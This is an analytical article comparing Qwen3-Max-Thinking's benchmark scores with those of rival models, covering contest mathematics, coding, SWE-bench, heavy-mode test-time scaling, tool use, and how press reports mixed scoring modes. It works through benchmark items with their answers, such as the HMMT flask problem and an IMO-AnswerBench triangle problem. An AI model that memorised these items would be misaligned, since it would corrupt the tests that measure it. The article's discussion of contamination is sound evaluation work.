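HMMT's *Theme Round* (2025), from the November tournament, opens with a problem about two one-litre flasks. Flask A is full of mercury, and flask B is partly full of gallium. Mark pours from A into B until B is full, mixes the contents of B, then pours the mixture back until A is full again. Flask B is now 30% mercury, and the task is to find the percentage of mercury in A. Pouring out some of a mixture doesn't change its proportions, so B was also 30% mercury when it was full. Mark must have poured in 0.3 litres of mercury, leaving 0.7 litres in A. He then poured back 0.3 litres of the mixture, which contained 0.09 litres of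 mercury. Flask A therefore ends up with 0.79 litres of mercury, or 79%.

A grader needs to check only that number. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, describes a grading procedure for such contests. A program extracts the model's final answer and tests whether it is mathematically equal to the official one, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. A language model also checks the answer, and a person reviews it if the two results differ. The models being tested can't use tools, except on a separate set of problems that require programming.

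Balunovic and colleagues run each model four times on every question and average the results. Alibaba seems to have used a different number of runs. Four runs of 30 problems produce 120 answers, and no number of correct answers out of 120 gives a score that rounds to 98.0% or 94.7%. Five is the smallest number of runs that fits both scores, with 147 and 142 correct answers out of 150.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking came second on HMMT Feb 25 with 98.0, behind GPT-5.2 at 99.4 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 97.5. If each model was run five times, the gap to GPT-5.2 would be about two answers in 150, and the lead over Gemini 3 Pro would be less than one. The top 1% of human participants in the February contest scored much lower, at 66.8%, according to Balunovic and colleagues.

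On HMMT Nov 25, Qwen3-Max-Thinking has the highest of the three available scores, 94.7, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro, at 93.3, is again about two answers in 150.

### Olympiad problems with short answers

IMO-AnswerBench has more problems, and they are harder. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose 400 problems from past national, regional and international mathematical olympiads, with 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They rated 115 of these at least as hard as the last and hardest problem of a day at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

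Since past olympiad problems and their solutions are widely available online, experts and language models altered the problems so that a memorised answer would not help. One problem from Austria's 2017 olympiad is to find the largest possible value of x+y+z for positive numbers x, y and z that satisfy 16xyz = (x+y)²(x+z)². The key step is to write (x+y)(x+z) as x(x+y+z) + yz. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the square of this expression is at least 4xyz(x+y+z). The problem's equation sets that square equal to 16xyz, so x+y+z can't exceed 4.

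In the altered version, a, b and c are the sides of a triangle that satisfy a²b² = 2(a+b−c)(b+c−a)(c+a−b), and the task is to maximise a+b+c. Writing x, y and z for the three brackets gives the Austrian problem with 32xyz in place of 16xyz, which changes the answer to 8. A model that repeated the original answer would get this one wrong.

Luong and colleagues tested five models on both versions, and each scored a modest 1.8 to 3.5 points lower on the altered problems.

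The team graded answers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can recognise the same answer in different forms. For example, "all real numbers except −4" should match an answer key that gives the same set as two intervals. The grader disagreed with human graders on only nine of 800 solutions, and in eight of those cases it rejected an answer that the humans accepted. Most scores in the paper are averages over eight runs.

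In the January table, GPT-5.2 leads on IMO-AnswerBench with 86.3. Claude Opus 4.5 (84.0), Qwen3-Max-Thinking (83.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (83.3) are within three problems of one another. Google's researchers made this benchmark and used it to develop their own models, but Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest score of the three American models, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

These are high scores by recent standards. In 2025, Luong and colleagues reported 80.0% for the special version of Gemini that reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO, and 73.1% for the best model from any other company. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-235B scored 53.8%.

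However, a correct final answer doesn't show that the model could have proved it. Another of the team's tests, which required full proofs, asked for every strictly increasing function that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried only straight-line functions, found g(x) = 5x and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 hadn't ruled out other kinds of function. Its response would earn full credit on IMO-AnswerBench but little or none in an olympiad. Qwen3-235B scored 5.2% on the harder set of proof problems. The January table includes no proof benchmark, so it can't show whether Qwen3-Max-Thinking has overcome this weakness.

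### When a contest problem stops being new

Like C-Eval's questions, contest problems can leak into a model's training text, and the model can then score well by remembering them.

Contests offer some protection against leakage because the organisers write new problems each time. Jain and colleagues recorded the date of every LiveCodeBench problem so that testers could choose only those published after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. They also used the dates to detect leakage. A DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, about when that model came out, and GPT-4o's fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, the month after its training data ended. The contests had not changed at those points, so the models had probably seen many of the older problems.

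This protection works only for problems newer than the model's training data. Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max, the underlying model, in September 2025. By then, every problem in LiveCodeBench v6 was at least five months old and the HMMT Feb 25 problems were seven months old, so the initial training text could have included all of them. Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3-Max-Thinking gives no training cutoff. The American models also came out long after these contests, so leakage could have raised every score in both rows and wouldn't necessarily favour Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

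Leakage is less likely to have affected HMMT Nov 25, but the comparison still isn't perfectly fair. The tournament took place on 8 November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro later that month, too soon to have trained it on the problems. Alibaba's model is dated 23 January 2026, so the problems could have entered its later training during the eleven weeks in between. There is no evidence that they did, but even slight leakage could explain the model's lead of two answers in 150. All three models with scores on both contests scored 2.3 to 4.2 points lower in November than in February. Leakage of the older problems could cause such a drop, but so could one or two harder problems in November.

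Balunovic and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing models with human contestants. If this year's contest is harder than last year's, people at a given rank score lower, and models should too. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 AIME, whose problems were already online. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher than expected, which the researchers called "extreme contamination". The effect was much smaller for HMMT, probably because it is less well known and fewer copies of its problems end up in training data.

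New problems aren't always original, either. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems closely resembling eight from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT Feb 25. Most of those nine were easy and hardly affected the results.

The original problems in IMO-AnswerBench are old, and every developer has probably trained on some of them. The altered versions became public only in November 2025, but Luong and colleagues expect them to end up in training data too.

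Even without leakage, two of these tests have become too easy to distinguish newer models well. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, stopped adding new models to its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard because scores had bunched together near the top. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and the top 50 models were within about seven points of one another. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini ranked above its much later GPT-5.5. Scores on the HMMT sets are also close to the maximum. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 100% on HMMT Feb 25 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a costlier version of the model in the January table. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, describes a move to the February 2026 contest and to Apex, a set of especially hard problems from 2025 competitions.

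### Repairing a real code base

SWE-bench Verified instead tests whether a model can fix or extend existing software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue (a user's report of a fault or missing feature) that the developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the whole code base as it was before the repair, and must edit the code to resolve the issue.

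OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because it uses the variable "kern" before giving it a value. The issue includes the input and the error message, but not the cause. The model has to find the function in SymPy's files, work out why some inputs skip the line that sets the variable, and change the code without breaking the cases that already work.

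The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. In this example, these tests check that kernS turns the text into the right expression. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the repair, to confirm that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

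A good answer to the card problem is a few lines of self-contained code. The SymPy repair may be just as short, but most of the work is finding where it belongs. The model usually does this as an agent, opening and searching files, running code and reading the results, often over many steps. The software that lets it do this, called the harness, therefore matters much more than in a contest. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, the older model GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

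Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, fourth behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9, GPT-5.2 at 80.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2. It fixed about 28 fewer bugs than Claude Opus 4.5 and about 24 fewer than GPT-5.2, but only four or five fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

### Flawed tasks and remembered repairs

"Verified" refers to a human check in 2024. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people on each task. They rejected 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests would fail a correct fix.

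That check missed many faults. Four weeks after Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

The most common fault was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In other tasks, the tests cover more than the issue does. One SymPy fix originally resolved three issues, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

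A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The leaders in the January table are close to that, at 80% to 81%. Some of their successes may also come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

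OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized about the benchmark. All three could reproduce repairs or task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of a repair from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, needed only the task's identification number. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but bias is unlikely to explain the finding because OpenAI published the exchanges and its own model did no better.

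OpenAI did not test any Qwen model for memorized repairs. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, more than its whole lead of 4.7 over Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking solved few of them, its deficit could largely reflect weaker recall of these projects. But it may have memorized just as many repairs, since Alibaba had access to the same public code. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell without the model's task-by-task results.

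OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which covers four programming languages and shows fewer signs of leakage. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on the public portion of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The January table doesn't include SWE-bench Pro.

### Is it better at contests than at repairs?

Relative to each rival, Qwen3-Max-Thinking does worse on SWE-bench Verified than it does on average across the contest benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, the two HMMT sets and IMO-AnswerBench).

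| Rival | Contest rows with both scores | Average gap in contests | Gap on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 3 | −1.9 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | +0.5 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | +5.2 | +2.2 |

The difference between contests and repairs is clearest against Claude Opus 4.5, which Qwen3-Max-Thinking roughly matches in contests but trails by 5.6 points on repairs. There is almost no such difference against Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it trails by five times as much on contest programming as on repairs. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, it is therefore better described as strong at mathematics and weaker at programming than as strong in contests and weaker at repairs.

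If the difference between contests and repairs is real, the way developers train reasoning models could explain it. Contest problems are well suited to reinforcement learning because they contain everything the model needs and a program can check the answers quickly. A repair takes many more steps, the feedback comes later, and a developer has to set up a working copy of each project before training. Alibaba does not report how much training went into each kind of task.

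A simpler explanation is that a model does better with a harness that suits the way it works. GPT-4's scores vary widely enough that this could easily account for a few points. The table has only one repository benchmark, and many of its tasks are faulty, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They do give a developer some reason to try Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 first for work on an existing code base, but little reason to prefer either one to Qwen3-Max-Thinking for contest-style mathematics.

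## Why do some reports say it leads on LiveCodeBench and IMO-AnswerBench?

Those reports use scores from heavy mode, which Alibaba published separately from the January table. In heavy mode, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 91.4 on LiveCodeBench and 91.5 on IMO-AnswerBench, higher than any score in the table for either benchmark. In standard mode, it came third on both.

The heavy-mode claims therefore compare Qwen3-Max-Thinking in a mode that uses more compute with rivals in their ordinary modes. OpenAI and Google also have modes that use more compute. Alibaba, OpenAI and Google have all published scores for such modes on GPQA and on HLE without tools, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's scores are the lowest of the three on both.

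### How heavy mode works

Heavy mode is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to answer a question without training the model further. The simplest form is parallel sampling, in which a final step combines several independent attempts into one answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

If the answers are short, the final step can be a vote. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and makes the same mistake the rest of the time. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model solves the problem only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct.

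Voting also discards the reasoning behind each answer, including correct steps in attempts that later went wrong, according to *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026).

Alibaba Cloud outlines a different procedure for heavy mode:

1. The model makes a limited number of attempts at the question.
2. A mechanism called "take-experience" distils the main insights from those attempts.
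3. The model works on the question again with these insights available. It doesn't have to derive known conclusions again, so it can concentrate on what is still uncertain.
4. The process repeats over several rounds before the model gives its answer.

Alibaba gives no worked example, but the triangle problem from IMO-AnswerBench shows how this could help. One attempt might prove that a+b+c can't exceed 8, while another finds only triangles with smaller totals. A vote would treat these as competing answers. A summary could instead record that 8 is an upper limit and that no attempt has yet found a triangle that reaches it. In the next round, the model could look for one, and sides of about 2.34, 2.34 and 3.31 would work.

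The summaries also save space, since the model's context window would fit only three attempts of the maximum length but could hold short summaries of many more.

### What Alibaba left out

Alibaba has not disclosed how many attempts the model makes in heavy mode, how many rounds it goes through, how it arrives at the final answer or what the mode costs. When Alibaba says heavy mode uses "roughly the same token consumption", it is comparing it with parallel sampling, not standard mode. Parallel sampling itself uses several times as many tokens as a single attempt.

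Moonshot disclosed more than Alibaba did about its heavy mode, which runs on the Kimi K2 Thinking model. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page, the model makes eight attempts at once, then reviews and combines them. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models With New Techniques* reports that this takes eight times the usual computation. Alibaba's heavy mode could use more or less than that.

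It is also unclear who can use heavy mode. Alibaba's launch post lists the model as available through Qwen Chat and the API, but doesn't mention heavy mode for either. The sample code turns on ordinary thinking and has no heavy-mode setting. A programmer could build something similar by calling the model repeatedly, but would have to guess the details.

### How much does the extra computation add?

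Alibaba reported heavy-mode scores for five benchmarks, along with scores from parallel sampling with about the same number of tokens. The last column below shows the share of the total gain that comes from parallel sampling alone.

| Benchmark | Standard mode | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode | Total gain | Share from parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 5.4 | 54% |
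| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 62% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 5.5 | 38% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 7.6 | 74% |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 8.5 | 71% |

Heavy mode adds an average of 6.7 points to the standard score. Of these, 4.1 come from parallel sampling, a well-known technique that other developers can also use, and 2.6 come from Alibaba's new method.

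LiveCodeBench is the exception, since Alibaba's method contributes more there than parallel sampling does. One likely reason is that programs are hard to combine by voting, because two correct programs rarely match line for line. Correct solutions to an olympiad problem can be matched by their final number. Alibaba doesn't explain how it combined the attempts in its parallel-sampling test. If it combined them poorly, the advantage of heavy mode would look larger than it is.

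### How the ranking changes

The next table compares each set of Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores with the four rivals' scores in the January table.

| Benchmark | Best rival | Rank in standard mode | Rank with parallel sampling | Rank in heavy mode | Heavy-mode lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92.4 (GPT-5.2) | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | +0.4 |
| HLE | 37.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | −1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 90.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | +0.7 |
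| IMO-AnswerBench | 86.3 (GPT-5.2) | 3rd | 1st | 1st | +5.2 |
| HLE with tools | 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1st | 1st | 1st | +12.5 |

If we substitute heavy-mode scores on these five benchmarks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads on seven of the 19 instead of four. Claude Opus 4.5 keeps its five leads, Gemini 3 Pro drops from five to four, and GPT-5.2 drops from five to three. Without the substitution, Qwen3-Max-Thinking loses to each American model on most of the benchmarks where both have scores. With it, Qwen3-Max-Thinking wins on most of them, by 11 to 7 against GPT-5.2, 9 to 8 against Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 to 9 against Gemini 3 Pro.

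Two of the three new leads are narrow. Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads by less than one question on GPQA and by about seven problems out of 1,055 on LiveCodeBench. Its lead on IMO-AnswerBench is larger, at about 21 problems out of 400.

### How the reports mixed the two modes

The three "global records" that Deep News reported are on the benchmarks where heavy mode moves the model into first place. Song gave 91.5 as the model's score on an olympiad-level mathematics test without mentioning heavy mode. 量子位 described the multi-round method and cited the same 91.5 as an example of its results, but called it the highest score without explaining that the rivals had not used a comparable mode.

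A summary that says Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads on LiveCodeBench and IMO-AnswerBench but trails on GPQA combines results from its standard and heavy modes. The model ranks third on all three benchmarks in standard mode and first on all three in heavy mode.

An AI-generated digest on Caixin's page has a similar problem. It ranks the model ahead of GPT-5.2 in scientific knowledge and coding but behind it in code debugging. The first two claims match the heavy-mode scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The third matches the standard-mode score on SWE-bench Verified, for which Alibaba published no heavy-mode score.

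Other articles mistook the parallel-sampling scores for the standard ones. VentureBeat's *Qwen3-Max Thinking beats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam* presented the rise from 90.3 to 92.8 on GPQA as the improvement from heavy mode, and Digital Applied labelled the 90.3 "Standard", but the standard score is 87.4. This mistake makes the gain from heavy mode look smaller than it is and standard mode look better. On HLE with tools, Digital Applied's table would lead a customer to expect 55.8 from standard mode, six points more than Alibaba reported.

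### Comparing it with the rivals' costly modes

GPT-5.2 Pro is probably the ordinary GPT-5.2 thinking model with a setting for parallel test-time compute, though OpenAI hasn't described in detail how it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5's Pro version that way, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in nearly the same way.

Google's equivalent is Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) attributes Deep Think's results to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got access on 4 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro a week later. Both were available before Alibaba's launch.

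| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking, heavy mode | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| HLE | 36.5 | 36.6 | 41.0 |
| HLE with tools | 58.3 | 50.0 | – |

The GPT-5.2 Pro scores come from OpenAI's launch post, and the Deep Think scores from Pichai, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Heavy mode's 92.8 on GPQA was not a record, since OpenAI and Google had already published higher scores, but the gaps are only about one and two questions. On HLE without tools, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is level with GPT-5.2 Pro but 4.5 points behind Deep Think.

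Alibaba still has a strong result on HLE with tools, where Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads GPT-5.2 Pro by 8.3 points. But the companies may not have used the same HLE questions, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't process the ones with images.

Neither rival's launch post gives a score in a high-compute mode for LiveCodeBench or IMO-AnswerBench, so the claims that Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads on them can't be tested directly. A rough test is to calculate how many of its errors a rival would have to eliminate to match Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score.

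On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking in heavy mode fails 8.6% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro fails 9.3%. This lead would probably disappear if Google used its costly Deep Think mode. Gemini 3 Pro would draw level by eliminating about 8% of its errors, and Deep Think eliminated 23% of its errors on GPQA, although only 6% on HLE.

The lead on IMO-AnswerBench is safer than the one on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5.2 would have to make 38% fewer errors to catch up, and on GPQA, GPT-5.2 Pro made only about 11% fewer errors than GPT-5.2. But tests of other models show that extra attempts can help more in mathematics than in science.

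### Do other models gain as much?

The best evidence about the rivals comes from *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at the Chinese company Meituan. It tested a range of models with the same kind of heavy mode. Each model attempted a problem 8 or 16 times, then read shortened versions of its attempts in random order, judged their reasoning and wrote a new answer. Its instructions were not to simply follow the majority, and to work out the answer again if every attempt seemed wrong.

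The table shows some of their results with eight attempts. BeyondAIME is a harder mathematics test than AIME. The last column is the average over four final answers.

| Model | Test | Average single attempt | Majority vote | After reviewing the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | BeyondAIME | 83.1 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | BeyondAIME | 69.9 | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT Feb 25 | 95.4 | 100 | 100 |
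| DeepSeek V3.2 | HMMT Feb 25 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 82.1 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which are both in the January table, also benefit from this treatment. Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.9 points on BeyondAIME, more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained on IMO-AnswerBench, although the tests differ. GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5, eliminated 32% of its errors on BeyondAIME with eight attempts and 41% with 16. GPT-5.2 would need to eliminate 38% of its errors on IMO-AnswerBench to catch up with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so it might or might not overtake it.

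Gains on GPQA were smaller and less consistent. With 16 attempts instead of eight, GPT-5's score after review fell from 89.9 to 87.2, and Claude 4.5's gain shrank to 0.2 points. The attempts often contained a correct answer that the model failed to pick out. At least one of GPT-5's eight attempts was right on 96.5% of the questions, though some of those must have been lucky guesses because each question has only four options.

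*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the method closest to Alibaba's, using a small model with about 8 billion parameters. At the highest setting, the model makes 32 attempts at a problem, keeps only the conclusion of each, and reads those conclusions before making four more attempts. It then reads the conclusions of those four and writes its answer.

Hu and colleagues started from a model that scored 64.6% on IMO-AnswerBench with one attempt. Voting raised its score to 69.7% with four attempts and 72.8% with 64, but only to 73.0% with 256. The multi-round method reached 78.4% with less than a sixth of the tokens used for 256 attempts. It also raised the model's score from 70.6% to 78.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 9.3% to 16.0% on the text questions in HLE. These gains are similar to or larger than Alibaba's, which makes Alibaba's numbers believable.

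But the improvement came partly from extra training. Hu and colleagues trained the model to combine attempts, while the voting results came from the version without that training. On programming problems, that version tended to ignore the earlier attempts and start again. The method also used about 2.3 million tokens per IMO-AnswerBench problem, 40 times as many as a single attempt.

Researchers disagree about whether extra computation should go into more independent attempts or more rounds that build on earlier ones. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared the two on five open models and three benchmarks with equal numbers of tokens. Building on earlier attempts beat voting on independent ones in 95.6% of the configurations. On HMMT problems, however, Hu and colleagues found that a set of parallel attempts worked better than a chain of single ones. Their model read the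 parallel attempts before answering, whereas Sharma and Chopra used a vote, so reading earlier attempts may matter more than whether the model produces them in parallel or in sequence.

Alibaba's approach combines several attempts with several rounds. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that such combinations beat methods that increase only the number of attempts or only the length of the reasoning. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) supports Alibaba's decision to limit the number of attempts. It found that parallel attempts repeated much of the same work and that accuracy didn't rise steadily with more or longer attempts.

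All five of Alibaba's heavy-mode benchmarks have answers that a grader can check against a key or a set of tests, so the benefit may not extend to open-ended writing. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tried up to 64 attempts per question with a 3-billion-parameter model and found no clear improvement on questions that need long answers. That model is far smaller than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so the result is only weak evidence about heavy mode. Hu and colleagues' model did improve on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 33.3% to 48.0%.

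### Should heavy mode count?

There is a reasonable case for counting heavy mode, because it uses the same model and produces one final answer without access to the answer key. The rivals' ordinary scores also involve a lot of computation, since OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort. If longer reasoning is allowed, there is no obvious reason to rule out a second attempt.

Heavy mode might also be good value. Alibaba charges $6 per million output tokens, compared with $14 for GPT-5.2 and $168 for GPT-5.2 Pro. If heavy mode used eight times as many tokens as standard mode, as Kimi's does, output that costs $6 in standard mode would cost $48. If the models' answers were otherwise similar in length, that would be much cheaper than GPT-5.2 Pro but more than three times as expensive as GPT-5.2.

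The arguments against counting the scores from Qwen's costly mode in the January table are stronger. Alibaba reported them for only five benchmarks of its choosing, so the other 14 rows would still contain standard-mode scores. The rivals' scores don't come from their own costly modes, and without a published cost, nobody can compare the models at equal expense.

Google makes a similar comparison in its own favour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page compares a February 2026 version of its costly mode, which scored 48.4% on HLE and 53.4% with tools, with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which scored 34.5% and 45.5%. The page leaves out GPT-5.2 Pro, although OpenAI had published higher scores for Pro than for Thinking two months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* document says the company generally takes rivals' scores from their makers and uses the highest reasoning setting available,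 but it doesn't explain why that excludes Pro.

The best comparison for the heavy-mode scores is with those of GPT-5.2 Pro and Deep Think. Against these systems, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is competitive, and its result on HLE with tools is unusually good. Developers who use the API as Alibaba documents it can expect the standard-mode scores.

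## How well does it search, use tools and plan?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is better at finding answers with tools than at carrying out tasks with them. It has the highest score in the January table on HLE with tools, where a model can search the web before answering an exam question. But it comes third or fourth on the four benchmarks that involve serving customers, calling software functions, running errands or drawing up plans.

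| Benchmark | Who built it | Tasks | What counts as success | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE with tools | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 2,500 expert questions | An answer that matches the reference | 49.8 | 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +4.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Sierra and the University of Toronto | 279 customer-service cases | A correctly resolved case | 82.1 | 85.7 (Claude Opus 4.5) | −3.6 |
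| BFCL-V4 | University of California, Berkeley | Function calls, web search and memory | Correct calls and answers, combined in a weighted average | 67.7 | 77.5 (Claude Opus 4.5) | −9.8 |
| VitaBench | Meituan | 400 everyday errands | Every item on a checklist met | 40.9 | 56.3 (Claude Opus 4.5) | −15.4 |
| DeepPlanning | Alibaba | 120 trips and 120 shopping lists | A plan or cart with no mistakes | 28.7 | 44.6 (GPT-5.2) | −15.9 |

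On the last four benchmarks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores an average of 8.5 points below Claude Opus 4.5 and about three points below Gemini 3 Pro. It beats GPT-5.2 by one to five points on three of the four, but trails it by 15.9 points on DeepPlanning.

### How the model uses its tools

Alibaba calls the model's ability to choose its own tools "adaptive" tool use. The model can search the web and run code, and in Alibaba's chat service it can also store facts about the user in a memory.

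In an example from 量子位, a user asks for the full text of a classical Chinese essay, *The Old Drunkard's Pavilion*, with every 也 (a particle that often ends a sentence) changed to 喵 ("meow"). The model finds the essay by searching and uses a program to replace the characters. Without tools, it would have to recall the essay from training and could easily miss a character.

Alibaba Cloud reports that search and memory also reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but gives no figures for this.

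### What search adds on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues designed HLE to have questions that a quick web search couldn't answer, but tools still raise every model's score in the January table. The last column below shows the net gain as a share of the questions each model got wrong without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Rise in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
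| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 35.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 13% |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking gains about twice as much from tools as GPT-5.2 and more than twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI reported a rise of 11.0 for GPT-5.2, from 34.5 without tools to 45.5 with search and Python, and using those figures makes little difference to the comparison.

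Qwen3-Max-Thinking may gain more from search partly because it knows less to begin with. Search helps a model that reasons well when it lacks a fact, but not when it already knows it. The two models with the highest scores without tools gain the least. But Claude Opus 4.5 starts from almost the same score as Qwen3-Max-Thinking and gains seven points less, so the starting score can't be the whole explanation.

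The search software could account for much of the rest. HLE doesn't come with a search engine, so each tester has to supply one and decide how many searches to allow, how much of each page the model sees and what happens when the results fill its context window. The Qwen team writes in its notes to the February table that its software deletes older search results once the results reach a set length. The team calls this "context folding" and says most search agents built on its model use it.

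Such details can affect scores more than the differences between models do. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with context folding and 78.6 with another way of discarding old material. This 9.6-point difference, for the same model on the same questions, is more than twice Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead on HLE with tools.

### Could a model look up the answers?

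HLE's questions and answers are on the public web. A model that searches for a question's wording may find the question and its answer, and get credit for research or reasoning it didn't do.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some leakage of this kind in every benchmark it examined. The leakage was worst in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where agents could find nearly a quarter of the answers online. The paper recommends running agents in a closed environment that keeps out pages containing the test. It also recommends using private or newly generated questions, and publishing the agents' searches and the pages they visited so that outsiders can check them.

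Very little leakage would change the ranking on HLE. Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't read images, and about 2,150 of the 2,500 questions are text-only. Its 4.0-point lead equals about 86 of those questions. If Alibaba's search tool let through the answers to 86 more questions than Google's did, the whole lead could come from leakage.

There is no evidence that this leakage happened, and it may have raised the rivals' scores too. The Qwen team's notes to the February table explain the context folding but don't name a search engine or list any blocked sites. OpenAI's launch post doesn't list blocked sites for GPT-5.2 either. Without the search records, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each model copied rather than found out for itself.

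The score of 49.8 is therefore good evidence that Qwen3-Max-Thinking and its search software work well together on hard questions, but weaker evidence that the model is the best at searching. In the February table, the model is behind all three American models on three of the four other search tests.

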